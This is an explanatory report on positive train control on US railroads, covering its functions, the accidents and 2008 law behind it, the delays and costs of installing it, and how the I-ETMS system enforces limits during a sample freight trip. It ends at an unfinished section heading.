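# Positive Train Control in the United States: What It Does and How Far It Prepares Railroads for Automated Trains

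## What is positive train control?

Positive train control (PTC) is a safety system on US railroads that automatically slows or stops a train when its crew is about to break certain limits, such as a speed restriction or a stop signal. A person still drives the train, and the system steps in only if that person fails to act. Federal law requires PTC on main lines where the largest freight railroads carry cargoes that are poisonous or toxic to inhale, or where there is regular intercity or commuter passenger service. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, estimates in its overview *PTC System Information* that the requirement covers about 60,000 miles of track and 20,000 locomotives. A system that meets the law must prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, entry into a work zone without permission, and movement through a main-line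 switch (the movable rails where tracks divide) that is in the wrong position.

### The people who run a train

An ordinary US freight train has a crew of two, a locomotive engineer and a conductor. The engineer drives from the leading cab. The conductor is in charge of the train as a whole, including its paperwork, the cars it picks up and drops off, and the switches that must be thrown by hand. When in the cab, the conductor also helps watch the signals. CiTTi Magazine's *FRA reassesses minimum safety requirements*, a report on the federal crew rule, describes this two-person crew as the normal minimum, with exceptions. The Code of Federal Regulations allows the second crew member to ride elsewhere on a moving train as long as the two can communicate directly and the second can still do the job. On passenger trains, the conductor usually works among the passengers, and the engineer is often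 alone in the cab.

The dispatcher decides where the train may go, working from an office that may be hundreds of miles away and usually handling many trains at once. A train's movement authority is its permission to occupy a stated stretch of track. On busy lines, the dispatcher grants it mostly by setting switches and clearing signals by remote control. On quieter lines, the dispatcher may grant it by radio, naming the two points between which the train may move.

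The dispatcher and the crew may work for different companies. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a host railroad as one with effective operating control over a segment of track. A tenant is any other railroad that operates on track where the law requires PTC, according to the definitions that precede the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for Positive Train Control systems* (2020). Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, is a tenant over much of its network. This complicates PTC considerably, because a tenant's locomotive must communicate with the host's system, respond to it, and cross from one company's track to another's without interruption.

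### Why trains need signals

A loaded freight train often cannot stop within the distance its engineer can see. The Washington Utilities and Transportation Commission, a state regulator, says an average freight train has 100 cars, weighs 12 to 20 million pounds, and takes over a mile to stop even in emergency braking. *Track Safety Basics*, from the rail-safety nonprofit Operation Lifesaver, gives the same distance for an average freight train at 55 mph. These are round figures meant for the public, and real distances vary with the train's weight, its brakes and the slope of the line. A curve, a hill or fog can easily cut the engineer's view to a fraction of a mile, and a train cannot steer around an obstacle.

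Railroads deal with this by dividing the track into blocks, fixed sections that normally hold one train at a time, with a signal at the entrance to each. On many lines, an electrical circuit through the rails detects a train in the block and sets the signals behind it. What a signal displays is called its aspect. In the simplest arrangement, a red signal protects the occupied block, and a yellow signal one block earlier warns the next engineer to be ready to stop at the red. According to *FRSign* (2020), a paper on teaching computers to read trackside signals, blocks are designed to be long enough for a train obeying the signals to stop. The engineer can therefore respond to conditions on track that is still out of sight.

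Railroaders call track without signals dark territory. Trains there move on the dispatcher's authority alone. The rails have no detection circuits, so no equipment on the ground shows where a train is, whether a rail has broken, or whether someone has left a switch lined the wrong way. Most dark lines are lightly used, low-speed branches, but a few are main lines.

Here, "main line" has a legal definition based partly on weight. For the largest freight railroads, the Federal Railroad Administration counts lines that carry more than 5 million gross tons a year, including the weight of both the trains and their loads. Lines with regular intercity or commuter passenger service fall under the mandate regardless of tonnage. The definition excludes yard and terminal areas where every train must keep to restricted speed.

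### Restricted speed

A train at restricted speed moves by sight. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) repeats the federal definition, which is a speed that lets the train stop within half the distance the operator can see and that never exceeds 20 mph. If both crews follow this rule, even two trains approaching each other can stop before they collide. Crews run at restricted speed in yards and terminals, and sometimes on the main line, such as when they follow another train into a block it still occupies. *Restricted Speed Enforcement for Positive Train Control Systems* (Liu, Holt and Zhang, 2024) describes restricted-speed operation as common on virtually every mile of automatically signalled track in the country.

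A crew can stay under the 20 mph limit and still break the rule. In the Federal Railroad Administration's example, a crew that can see 20 car lengths of clear track must be able to stop within 10, or 600 feet if the cars are 60 feet long. Stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a train that needs a mile to stop from 55 mph needs about 700 feet from 20 mph, which is too far. The right speed varies with curves and weather, and the advisory places the responsibility for choosing it "squarely on the operating crew." Many PTC configurations have a Restricted Mode for these movements, which enforces the upper limit but leaves the crew to choose a safe speed below it.

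### A supervisor for the driver

Signals and movement authorities protect a train only if its crew obeys them. An engineer who misreads a signal, loses track of the train's location or falls asleep can run past a red signal even when all the equipment on the line is working properly. PTC is designed for these cases, and the Federal Railroad Administration's overview describes it as technology that can control a train's speed and movement "should a train operator fail to take appropriate action."

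If the engineer of a train approaching a red signal brakes in time, PTC does not intervene. Otherwise, the computer on the locomotive applies the brakes so that the train stops short of the signal. This automatic braking is called enforcement. A well-run trip may have none, and the engineer then drives the train much as before PTC.

Most PTC in the United States is an overlay: railroads added it on top of their existing signals and rules, which remain in force. The dispatcher still grants authority, and the engineer must still comply with the signals. In an advisory, the Federal Railroad Administration calls PTC "a safety overlay" and asks railroads to tell employees clearly that it does not reduce the crew's responsibility. One exception on the agency's list of PTC types is Communications-Based Train Control, a stand-alone system that replaces the previous method of operation. The two most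 important PTC systems are the Interoperable Electronic Train Management System (I-ETMS), which the large freight railroads chose, and the Advanced Civil Speed Enforcement System (ACSES), which Amtrak uses on its Northeast Corridor.

### Protection, operation and the grades of automation

PTC is a form of automatic train protection (ATP), equipment that supervises a human driver and intervenes to prevent danger. In automated train operation (ATO), a machine controls the power and brakes, with or without people aboard. The two are often combined. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) describes ATO as driving within the limits that ATP enforces. An automated metro train has both, so ATP can stop the train if ATO goes wrong. A freight train with PTC and no other automation has ATP, and a human drives it.

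Engineers use a scale called the grades of automation to describe how far a railway has gone from one to the other. The scale is most familiar from metros and other urban lines. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) traces its status as the industry's usual classification to an international standard, IEC 62290-1. Each grade specifies who is responsible for each task. The table follows Athar and colleagues' breakdown but omits passenger doors, which staff handle up to grade 3.

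| Grade | Keeps trains apart and within speed limits | Drives | Watches the track ahead | Handles emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: on sight | People | People | People | People |
| 1: manual driving with protection | Machine | People | People | People |
| 2: semi-automatic | Machine | Machine | People | People |
| 3: driverless, staff aboard | Machine | Machine | Machine | People |
| 4: unattended | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

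PTC belongs at grade 1, which Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research body, defines as manual driving under the protection of ATP. That definition fairly describes a US train with PTC. The Federal Register's *Automation in the Railroad Industry* (2018), a notice in which the FRA asked the industry how far railroads could and should automate, described grade 1 more loosely as manual operation, without mentioning protection. It likened grade 0 to a streetcar running in mixed traffic.

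The scale fits PTC only roughly in places, because it suits metros better than American freight lines. At grade 1 in the table, a machine keeps trains apart. Where PTC is an overlay, this is still done primarily by the signal system, or in dark territory by a human dispatcher with computer assistance, and PTC serves as a backup. Operation at restricted speed is even further from the table's grade 1. A crew following another train into an occupied block has to watch the track ahead to avoid a collision, which is close to grade 0 apart from the enforced speed limit. A train can therefore spend most of a trip at grade 1 and drop nearly to grade 0 for a few miles.

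### From supervising to driving

The central question about PTC's future is whether a system that supervises the engineer could become the basis for one that drives the train. There is good reason to think it could, because an automatic driver would have to follow the same speed limits and movement authorities as an engineer, and PTC already delivers them to the locomotive in computer-readable form on tens of thousands of miles of track.

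The US industry's own concept for automated freight trains builds on PTC. *Automated Train Operations (ATO) Safety and Sensor Development* (Stoehr, Dvorak and colleagues, 2023), a report for the FRA, divides the work among three systems. PTC enforces the limits. Energy management software works the throttle and brakes to move the train within those limits and save fuel. A third system monitors the train and its surroundings and responds to hazards that a crew would normally handle. Railroads already had PTC and energy management when the project began. The 2018 Federal Register notice says that railroads often use energy management and compares it to cruise control in a car. A freight train running on both systems, with an engineer watching the track, is much like grade 2, at least while the software is in control.

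The case for caution is that supervising a train is a much narrower task than driving one. PTC compares the train's position and speed with a set of limits and brakes if the train is about to exceed one. A driver also has to get a heavy train moving and respond to hazards that are not in any database, such as a truck stuck on a crossing, a person on the track or a washed-out embankment. PTC does not monitor for these hazards, and the Federal Railroad Administration warns that in Restricted Mode it does not even detect standing railroad equipment.

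European work points to the same gap. To go beyond grade 2, the specification from Europe's Rail had to add two components to the existing design, one to replace the driver's perception and one to replace the driver's behavior when something goes wrong. *RailGoerl24* (2025), a paper presenting test data for software that detects people near the track, calls watching the train's path the most challenging of the driver's tasks and the obstacle to grades 3 and 4 on main lines. Fully automated metros largely avoid the problem by running in tunnels and other mostly enclosed spaces. Few freight lines could do the same, because they have road crossings and run through open countryside.

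According to the Federal Register notice, the Department of Transportation separates lower from higher levels of car automation by whether the human driver or the automated system is primarily responsible for monitoring the surroundings. A similar boundary on the railway scale falls between grades 2 and 3, two steps above PTC.

The safety benefit of a human lookout is less clear at speed. A train that needs a mile to stop from 55 mph cannot stop in time for a truck first seen half a mile away, whether by an engineer or a camera. The engineer can still sound the horn and start braking, which may give people time to get clear and will make the impact less severe. A machine that replaced the engineer would have to do at least that much, and also handle movements at restricted speed, where avoiding a collision depends on seeing the obstacle in time.

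## Why did Congress require it, and why did installation take twelve years?

Congress required PTC in October 2008, a month after a commuter train in Los Angeles ran past a red signal into the path of a freight train. By then, accident investigators had been asking for something like it for almost 40 years. The law gave railroads until the end of 2015, but they did not finish until the end of 2020.

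### The long campaign

Automatic braking on US railroads is older than that campaign. In 1922, the Interstate Commerce Commission, then the safety regulator, ordered railroads to install train control on at least one division used by passenger trains. Two years later it added a second division on each railroad, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Status of Positive Train Control Implementation* (2015). The equipment was expensive to maintain. As passenger traffic declined after the Second World War, the commission let railroads retire many of these systems, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010). Germany, Britain and France have had some form of automatic train control since the 1930s.

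The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot issue rules, led the modern campaign. In August 1969, an engineer near Darien, Connecticut, failed to stop at a red signal, and two commuter trains collided head-on, killing four people. The NTSB asked the FRA to study whether it could require automatic train control. In 1987, after a collision between a commuter train and a freight train injured 153 people, the NTSB asked for a binding requirement. It put the technology on its first Most Wanted List of safety improvements in 1990 and kept it there until after Congress acted.

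The NTSB (2021) counts 154 accidents in its files that PTC could have prevented, from Darien to Carey, Ohio, in 2019. The most recent casualty totals are from 2019. In February, CNN (2019) reported the board's figures as 303 deaths and 6,800 injuries over 50 years. The NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) put the deaths at "almost 300" that June, so the exact number is a little uncertain.

The count of accidents is certainly too low, because it includes only those the NTSB investigated. A joint FRA and industry group identified 728 preventable accidents between 1988 and 2001 alone. But the death toll averages about six a year, which is small compared with other deaths on the railroad. Collisions at road crossings and trespassing on the tracks, which PTC is not designed to prevent, account for 95 percent of rail-related deaths, according to FRA figures in *Positive Train Control* (2013), a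 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

Partly for this reason, the FRA supported the technology for years without requiring it. It told Congress in 1994 that the safety benefits could not justify a mandate under normal cost-benefit principles, and reached the same conclusion in 2004. Meanwhile, it spent about $40 million on prototypes, and in 2005 it issued a rule meant to make voluntary installation easier.

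The railroads also tested two advanced systems in the 1980s with fair success, but dropped them, mainly because of the cost. Amtrak installed ACSES between New Haven and Boston from 2000 to 2002. In December 2006, the freight railroad BNSF won approval to use an early version of the Electronic Train Management System, the forerunner of I-ETMS, on 35 sections of its network. These systems worked, but nobody had a plan to install them nationwide. The Federal Railroad Administration says that railroads, regulators and the NTSB generally accepted the slow pace because of the expense, despite some disagreement.

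### Graniteville and Chatsworth

On the evening of January 5, 2005, a Norfolk Southern crew left its train on a track serving a factory in Graniteville, South Carolina. The crew was supposed to reset the switch so that the next train would stay on the main line. The conductor and brakeman had been on duty since 7 a.m., and when they began work there they had 50 minutes left before the federal 12-hour limit, according to an NTSB letter. The brakeman later told investigators he was not "100 percent" sure he had reset the switch.

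Nobody had set the switch back to the main track. This was dark territory, so no signal warned the next train. At about 2:39 a.m., a freight train moving at 47 mph ran through the switch onto the factory track and hit the parked train. The collision punctured a tank car of chlorine. The gas killed the engineer and eight other people, and about 554 went to hospitals with breathing difficulties, according to the NTSB's *Collision of Norfolk Southern Freight Train 192*. About 5,400 people had to leave their homes.

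The crew of the moving train had done nothing wrong. The function that stops a train before a main-line switch in the wrong position would have protected them. It depends on a device at the switch that reports the switch's position to the approaching locomotive. Equipment that only enforced signals would have been useless at Graniteville, which had no signals.

On the afternoon of September 12, 2008, a dispatcher planned for a Metrolink commuter train to wait at a red light near Chatsworth station in Los Angeles while a Union Pacific freight train left the single main track and entered a siding. The commuter train left the station, about a mile from the signal, and reached 54 mph. Its engineer slowed to 42 mph for a speed restriction, but passed the red light, which was working, and ran through a switch set against the train. A quarter of a mile later, the two trains collided on a sharp curve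 at a combined speed of 83 mph. The engineer never braked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NTSB tries to sort it all out*.

The NTSB's *Collision of Metrolink Train 111 With Union Pacific Train LOF65-12* (2010) cites phone records showing that the Metrolink engineer received seven text messages from one person that afternoon and sent six replies. The impact drove the commuter locomotive about 52 feet into the first passenger car and killed 25 people, including the engineer. The railroad already prohibited using a phone while driving, but managers had no good way to see what an engineer was doing alone in a cab. The NTSB named the lack of PTC as a contributing cause because PTC would have stopped the train short of the red signal.

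### The 2008 act

Congress was working on a PTC mandate before the Chatsworth collision, although people often describe the mandate as a response to it. The House passed a bill in October 2007 that required PTC on the largest freight railroads' track by the end of 2014 and allowed two-year extensions. The Senate passed a narrower version on August 1, 2008, with a deadline at the end of 2018. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, 25 preventable accidents had killed more than 34 people since 2001.

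Negotiators were still reconciling the two bills when the trains collided at Chatsworth. Within three weeks, both chambers had agreed on a final text with a deadline of December 31, 2015, which the FRA had no authority to extend. President George W. Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act on October 16. Some kind of mandate would probably have passed anyway, but the collision seems to have made it pass faster and perhaps with less room for delay.

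The act covers two kinds of main line, passenger routes and busy freight routes with toxic cargo, which roughly match the two accidents. The freight requirement applies only to Class I railroads, the largest freight companies, but it covers any of their busy lines that carry any amount of a cargo such as chlorine. In the end, 41 railroads had to comply: the seven Class I companies, Amtrak, 28 commuter railroads and five smaller freight railroads that host passenger trains.

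Each railroad had 18 months to submit a plan. The FRA published its detailed technical rule in January 2010, which left railroads just under six years to design, build, test and install the equipment.

### Why railroads missed the deadline

Railroads had to equip about 18,000 locomotives, install 38,000 trackside units to report the state of signals and switches, and replace 12,000 signals. GAO found that the systems needed more than 20 major components, many of which did not exist when Congress passed the act. In August 2013, nearly all the freight railroads GAO interviewed did not expect the final version of the I-ETMS office server, which sends data to the locomotives, until 2014. To save time, railroads began wiring locomotives before the software was ready, then had to take them out of service again to finish the job.

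Testing was also slow. One railroad told GAO that components behaved differently on the track than in the laboratory, so it had to find and fix each fault, then test again. Amtrak had already seen how long this could take in Michigan, where it first demonstrated a system in 1996 but did not put it into service until 2001.

The act's interoperability requirement made installation harder. Every tenant's locomotives had to work with every host's system, so a railroad could not plan only for its own trains on its own track. Only four major suppliers had proven products in use in the United States, and they sold different technologies. Some of these used radios in neighboring frequency bands, where a strong transmission from one could drown out a weak signal meant for another.

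The railroads also needed the legal right to broadcast on particular radio frequencies. The freight railroads secured most of what they needed in the 220 megahertz band. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the airwaves, told commuter railroads to buy or lease frequencies from existing license holders. Some holders were using the frequencies and would not sell, some wanted terms the railroads considered unreasonable, and some were in court over who owned the license. The problem was worst in big cities, where most commuter trains run.

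Antennas also delayed installation. In 2013, the FCC asked railroads to stop building radio towers that had not gone through environmental review, which includes notifying Native American tribes, while the agency looked for a faster review process. FRA officials told GAO that they had not expected this.

Commuter railroads were also short of money. They depend on fares and public funds, and their trade association estimated that PTC would cost them at least $2 billion. The FRA asked Congress for more than $5 billion for PTC in the budgets for 2011 through 2015 and got $42 million. It drew about $650 million from other grant programs and lent $967 million to New York's transit authority for two commuter railroads. Even a commuter railroad with enough money often had to wait for the freight company or Amtrak to equip the track it used.

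The regulator's own reviews could also cause delays. The FRA had ten PTC specialists and one supervisor to review safety plans that could each run to hundreds of pages, and it expected each review to take six to nine months. By August 2015, it had received only three of the 38 plans it needed.

These obstacles were real, but railroads facing many of the same ones made very different progress. By July 2015, BNSF, which had started years before the mandate, had fully equipped 2,389 of its 6,000 locomotives, and CSX had equipped 812 of 3,900. Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern, with nearly 10,000 between them, reported none. Metrolink, the railroad in the Chatsworth collision, had equipped all 109 of its locomotives. The gap was somewhat smaller than these counts imply, because Union Pacific had mapped all of its required track and installed 1,855 locomotive radios. Even so, technology and regulation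 are unlikely to explain the whole delay. How early a railroad started and how much priority it gave the work must have mattered too.

### A smaller network

While installing PTC, the freight railroads also tried to reduce the amount of track that needed it. Under the FRA's 2010 rule, 2008 traffic determined which lines the mandate covered. A railroad that later moved its toxic cargo off a line could leave PTC out only if it passed two tests, one on whether rerouting the cargo was justified and one on the risk that would remain on the original line.

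The Association of American Railroads, which represents the large freight companies, sued over these tests in July 2010. In a March 2011 settlement, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) agreed to propose dropping them, and it dropped them in a final rule in May 2012. A railroad could then leave Positive Train Control off any line that would carry neither passengers nor toxic cargo at the end of 2015. The FRA says its changes to the rule cut the required network from about 70,000 miles to about 60,000.

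This was a sensible saving if the purpose was to protect passengers and people living near the tracks, but it did less to protect train crews and track workers. A collision between two freight trains is just as dangerous for their crews on a line that carries no chlorine.

### The extension, and three more crashes

GAO's September 2015 report, *Positive Train Control*, found that 20 of 29 railroads expected to finish one to five years after the deadline, and three could not give a date. From January 1, 2016, the FRA could have fined a railroad $16,000 a day for each unfinished section of track, or $25,000 if the violation was willful. It could also have stopped service on some routes, though it warned that this might seriously disrupt freight and passenger traffic.

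That October, Congress passed the Positive Train Control Enforcement and Implementation Act of 2015, which moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railroads that could show enough progress. In 2013, GAO had recommended letting the FRA set deadlines case by case, partly because it doubted that every railroad could finish by 2018. Only four railroads met the 2018 deadline, and the other 37 received extensions.

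Serious accidents continued while the work went on.

- **Philadelphia, May 12, 2015.** An Amtrak train entered a 50 mph curve at 106 mph and derailed. Eight people died.
- **DuPont, Washington, December 18, 2017.** An Amtrak train derailed on a 30 mph curve at 78 mph, and some of its cars fell onto a highway. Three people died.
- **Cayce, South Carolina, February 4, 2018.** A freight crew left a switch set for a siding, and an Amtrak train ran through it and hit a parked freight train at about 50 mph. Amtrak's engineer and conductor died. The railroad CSX had turned off the signals there while workers upgraded them for PTC.

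The first two were speeding accidents, which PTC prevents by enforcing the speed limit on the curve. The Cayce accident involved the same error as the one at Graniteville, 13 years earlier in the same state. In testimony reproduced by Metroforensics (2018), the NTSB counted 22 preventable accidents and 29 deaths in the decade after the 2008 act.

### Completion

Progress is hard to track from year to year because the published measures changed. Early reports counted equipment, and later ones counted the track and railroads where PTC was operating.

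| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| End of 2012 | Less than 1 percent of locomotives fully equipped, and about a third of trackside units installed |
| Mid-2015 | More than half of Class I locomotives at least partly equipped, and about half of trackside units installed |
| End of 2018 | Four of 41 railroads finished |
| December 29, 2020 | PTC operating on all required lines |

The FRA announced completion two days before the final deadline. PTC was operating on 57,536 route miles, according to Progressive Railroading's *FRA* (2020), and railroads reported that tenant railroads' trains could operate with host railroads' PTC systems wherever the law required it. GAO puts the national network at about 160,000 miles, so PTC covers a little over a third of it (the FRA's current overview rounds PTC mileage to 60,000). Those lines carry much more than a third of the traffic because the mandate targets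 busy freight routes and regular passenger service.

### What it cost

The FRA never claimed that the mandate's safety benefits would cover its costs. In *Positive Train Control Systems*, FRA economist Roskind (2009) compared 20 years of costs with the value of preventing accidents. The analysis used two discount rates, which give less weight to later costs and benefits.

| Over 20 years | 3 percent discount rate | 7 percent discount rate |
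|---|---|---|
| Costs | $13.2 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Safety benefits | $674 million | $440 million |
| Cost per dollar of benefit | About $20 | About $22 |

To calculate the benefit, Roskind started with the 728 accidents from 1988 to 2001, which had cost society about $64 million a year. That figure valued each death at $6 million and included injuries, damage and delay. The accident database generally missed the worst accidents because their official cause was often still listed as "under investigation," so Roskind added five of them separately, including Graniteville and Chatsworth. Spread over 40 years, these five came to another $45 million a year.

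The total was about $109 million. Roskind assumed that other safety measures would remove a quarter of it and that PTC would prevent 80 percent of the rest:

$109 million × 0.75 × 0.80 ≈ $65 million a year

About $26 million of this was for deaths, which at $6 million each works out to between four and five lives a year.

The costs were much higher, averaging $883 million a year at the 3 percent rate. Roskind put the cost of the Chatsworth collision at $383 million, so PTC would have had to prevent more than two accidents of that size every year to break even. Most of the money was for maintenance, which was expected to cost $816 million a year even after installation, over 12 times the annual safety benefit.

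GAO reviewed the analysis and found weaknesses, including some data that were ten years old. It had little confidence in the exact figures but agreed that the costs outweighed the benefits. Because the estimated costs were 20 times the benefits, the conclusion would hold even with quite large errors. Doubling the value assigned to a life, for example, would raise the benefits by only about 40 percent.

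Installation cost far more than Roskind expected. By completion, the Class I railroads had spent nearly $11.5 billion and commuter railroads over $4 billion, according to their trade associations. Roskind had estimated $5.4 billion for installation, or $9.4 billion in the high-cost case. The $13.2 billion estimate also included 20 years of maintenance. The later spending is not adjusted for inflation and may include items that the analysis left out, but neither is likely to explain why the combined $15.5 billion is nearly three times the $5.4 billion estimate. Federal grants and loans provided $3.4 billion.

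### Was it worth it?

The main objection to the mandate is that the money could have saved more lives elsewhere. Crossings or trespassers are involved in 95 percent of rail-related deaths, so a program aimed at those would have had more deaths to prevent. Ellig, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, points out that the congressional hearings and committee reports on the act contain no analysis of alternatives. The FRA could not choose an alternative later because the act specified what it had to require.

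That is a strong criticism of how Congress made the decision, but it does not quite prove that another program would have done better. That would require showing, for example, how many lives a given sum would save at crossings, where some deaths may also be expensive to prevent. Still, at PTC's four or five lives a year for $883 million, an alternative would not need to be very efficient to save more lives for the same money.

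The best argument for the mandate is probably that averages are a poor guide to rare disasters. Graniteville was a small town, and the chlorine escaped in the middle of the night. A similar release in a large city could kill many more people, and the 40 years of accidents behind the FRA's estimate include nothing like that. This risk could justify spending well above the average loss, but spending 20 times as much would make sense only if such a disaster were both far worse than Graniteville and fairly likely. As a rough check, the 29 deaths the NTSB counted over the decade of waiting come to about three a year, which does not suggest that the FRA had underestimated the danger.

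Supporters are also right that the voluntary approach had failed. Nearly four decades after Darien, PTC covered only a few lines, and it is difficult for one railroad to build a system that has to work across company boundaries. The Federal Railroad Administration described the act as a public policy decision that safety warranted PTC "despite the implementation costs." Congress is entitled to make that choice, particularly to protect passengers and neighbors who have no control over how a train is run, but it could still have considered what else the money would buy.

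The remaining defense is that PTC would eventually pay for itself in other ways. In *Positive Train Control*, Resor, Smith and Patel estimated that a system covering all 99,000 route miles of the Class I network would cost $2.3 billion to $4.4 billion to install and bring in $2.2 billion to $3.8 billion a year. The FRA, more cautiously, calculated that fuel savings, better dispatching and freight diverted from trucks might close the gap in 20 to 25 years, but it left these benefits out of its main totals because they were so uncertain. Railroad representatives told Congress that PTC would bring no business benefits, or only ones they could get more easily in other ways.

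The early evidence supported the railroads' position, at least on fuel. One company told GAO that its energy management software already saved 4 to 6 percent and that linking it to PTC might save another 1 to 2 percent. That additional saving would be worth $88 million to $175 million a year, based on the $8.75 billion annual fuel bill in Roskind's analysis. This is more than the estimated safety benefit, but the two together would cover less than a third of expected maintenance costs.

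## How does the system know what a train is allowed to do?

The Code of Federal Regulations requires PTC to "reliably and functionally prevent" train collisions, overspeed derailments, unauthorized entry into work zones and movement through wrongly set main-line switches. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Information Guide on Positive Train Control* (2022) describes the rule as performance-based, meaning it sets the required result and each railroad chooses the technology.

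For every function, the locomotive's computer needs the train's position and the current limits for the track ahead. The functions differ mainly in where those limits come from.

### The four functions

PTC can prevent most collisions without data on the other train's location. *Rail Transit Shared Use and Control Systems Study* (Light, McEvoy and Kanarek, 2014) describes the method for the three main PTC designs. The onboard computer needs the location of each signal ahead and whether it shows stop, and it brakes the train short of a red one. At an interlocking, a junction where the signals and switches are linked, the signal system will not clear signals for two conflicting routes at once. Between interlockings, it keeps trains from entering the same track from opposite ends. In dark territory, which has no signals, the computer uses the limits of the movement authority the dispatcher has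 given the train.

This method does not fully protect a train from one coming up behind it. US railroads generally let a train enter an occupied block at restricted speed, whereas British practice is to keep it out. PTC enforces the US rule, and the regulation treats a system as preventing collisions there if it enforces the upper limit of restricted speed, which is 15 or 20 mph depending on the railroad. Where the limit is 20 mph, a train could therefore hit the one ahead at 19 mph while its PTC was working as the law requires.

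The regulation is stricter where two railroads cross at the same level and only one has PTC. PTC must be able to stop trains on the equipped line. If trains cross at more than 40 mph, the other line needs protection too. This can be some other equipment that enforces a stop, or a derail, a device that takes a train off the rails before it reaches the crossing. A line with a derail must also have a 20 mph limit on the approach.

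To prevent derailments from excessive speed, the computer needs the permanent limit at every point on the route and any slow orders, which are temporary limits for problems such as damaged track. Where one track branches from another, the limit often depends on which way the switch is set, so the computer also needs the switch position. On track with no way of detecting a broken rail, the regulation also caps speeds at 59 mph for passenger trains and 49 mph for freight trains. At restricted speed, PTC may enforce only the general 20 mph cap, even if the limit through a particular switch is 10 mph.

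The dispatcher supplies the boundaries of a work zone. The computer must stop the train before the first boundary unless the train has permission to enter from the dispatcher or from the roadway worker in charge, who is responsible for the safety of the people on the track. PTC protects only the zone that the dispatcher entered, even if the workers asked for the wrong track.

How PTC must handle a wrongly set switch depends on whether the line has signals. On a line without signals, it must stop the train before any main-line switch that is in the wrong position or whose position is unknown. Graniteville lacked this protection. On a line with signals, a red signal protects a switch inside an interlocking, and PTC enforces the stop. But at an ordinary hand-operated switch between interlockings, the regulation usually requires only restricted speed.

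As a result, a quiet line without signals can have stronger protection against a misplaced hand-operated switch than a busy signalled one. The reasoning seems to be that the signal system has already detected the misplaced switch and displayed a signal to slow down, and that a crew moving at restricted speed should see the switch in time to stop. The regulation still requires a full stop where even a slow movement could put the train in another's path, such as at a hand-operated crossover between two main tracks.

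PTC must also warn the crew or intervene if a movable bridge is out of position, if the dispatcher has issued an order about a faulty road-crossing warning, or if a hazard detector connected to the system raises an alarm.

### The parts of I-ETMS

In I-ETMS, the system used on most of the network, the onboard computer works out what the train may do and when to brake, based on information from the office and the trackside equipment.

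Much of that information is in a track database stored on the locomotive. The database is a map that gives the location of every signal, the permanent speed limits, and the operating rules for each stretch of track. The computer uses GPS to find the train's place on the map. When the GPS signal drops out, the computer uses a wheel-rotation sensor to estimate how far the train has gone since its last GPS position.

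GPS as used in I-ETMS cannot reliably distinguish between two parallel tracks, so at the start of the trip the crew has to tell the computer which track the train is on. After that, the computer follows the train from one track to another by combining the train's position with reports of how the switches ahead are set.

Those reports come from wayside interface units, devices installed at signals and switches to broadcast their state regularly by radio. The railroads use the 220 megahertz band, which commuter railroads had such trouble obtaining. Each message contains a code, and the computer uses the track database to look up what the code means at that location.

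The remaining part, the back office server, connects the dispatcher's computer to the trains. It sends movement authorities, temporary speed limits, work zones and updates to the track database. *Higher Reliability and Capacity Train Control* (Vieira, Rosales-Yepez et al., 2022), a study for the FRA, reports that locomotives can reach the office by 220 megahertz radio, cellular network or Wi-Fi, although Wi-Fi is usually available only in yards and terminals.

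I-ETMS leaves train separation to the signals and the dispatcher, so its server does not need a safety-grade record of every train's position. Dispatchers' screens show where trains are, but Light and colleagues found that staff typically attach the train names by hand, and that the data were not reliable enough for keeping different types of train apart.

### One train's trip

Suppose a freight train is about to leave a yard and run 100 miles over a signalled line with two main tracks. This account of its trip follows Light and colleagues, who wrote while the railroads were still developing I-ETMS, so some details may have changed.

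Before the train moves, the engineer starts initialization by logging in and selecting every railroad whose track the train will use. The onboard computer checks that it has the latest software. It then compares its track database with the current version from each railroad's office and downloads whatever is missing. The offices also send the orders now in force, including temporary speed limits, work zones and reports of faulty crossing warnings.

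The next step is to verify the train's identity and its consist (its locomotives and cars), which affects how quickly it can stop. The crew enters which of the two tracks the train is on. The train must also pass a departure test of its PTC equipment if one is due.

Once the train is under way, the back office sends it a message every three minutes about the current orders and track data. The computer can use this to check that its copy is up to date.

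When the train is forty miles into its trip, an inspector finds a defect in the track ahead, and the dispatcher imposes a 25 mph limit between two mileposts. The dispatcher's computer passes the order to the back office server, which sends it to the locomotive. The order lists the track, the speed, and the points where the limit begins and ends. The onboard computer adds this limit to the permanent limits from the map and enforces whichever is lowest at each point. It also calculates where the train would have to start braking to slow to 25 mph by the first milepost.

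The dispatcher gives the crew the same order by voice radio. The voice order matters because I-ETMS cannot guarantee that a newly issued limit will reach the train. The engineer has to obey the limit whether or not it appears on the screen.

Next, the train approaches a work zone. When it is within three miles, a warning appears on the screen, and the engineer radios the roadway worker in charge. If the worker agrees to let the train through, the engineer repeats the permission back and the worker confirms it. The engineer then presses a key on the PTC display to cancel the stop at the boundary. If the engineer does not press the key, the computer stops the train before the zone.

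The worker gives the engineer permission by voice, and the computer's only evidence of it is the engineer's key press. In the 2014 design, the worker could watch approaching trains on a portable screen, with a slight delay, but could not use the screen to release the stop. This arrangement protects workers well from an engineer who has forgotten about the zone, but much less from one who wrongly believes the worker has given permission.

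Finally, the train approaches a red signal. The computer has the signal's location from the track database, and the wayside unit there is broadcasting that the signal shows stop. If the engineer does not brake in time, the computer applies the brakes. If the signal clears first, the unit broadcasts the change and the computer removes the requirement to stop, often before the engineer can see the signal.

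Some red signals let a train enter an occupied block after it stops. I-ETMS enforces the stop and then limits the train to 20 mph. Other signals let a train pass at restricted speed without stopping. For these, the computer sets up a stop at the signal but cancels it once the train has slowed to 20 mph.

Throughout the trip, a recorder on the locomotive stores the orders shown to the engineer, the PTC warnings and any automatic braking. The regulation requires this, along with a record of whether PTC was active, had failed or had been switched off.

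### When a message goes stale

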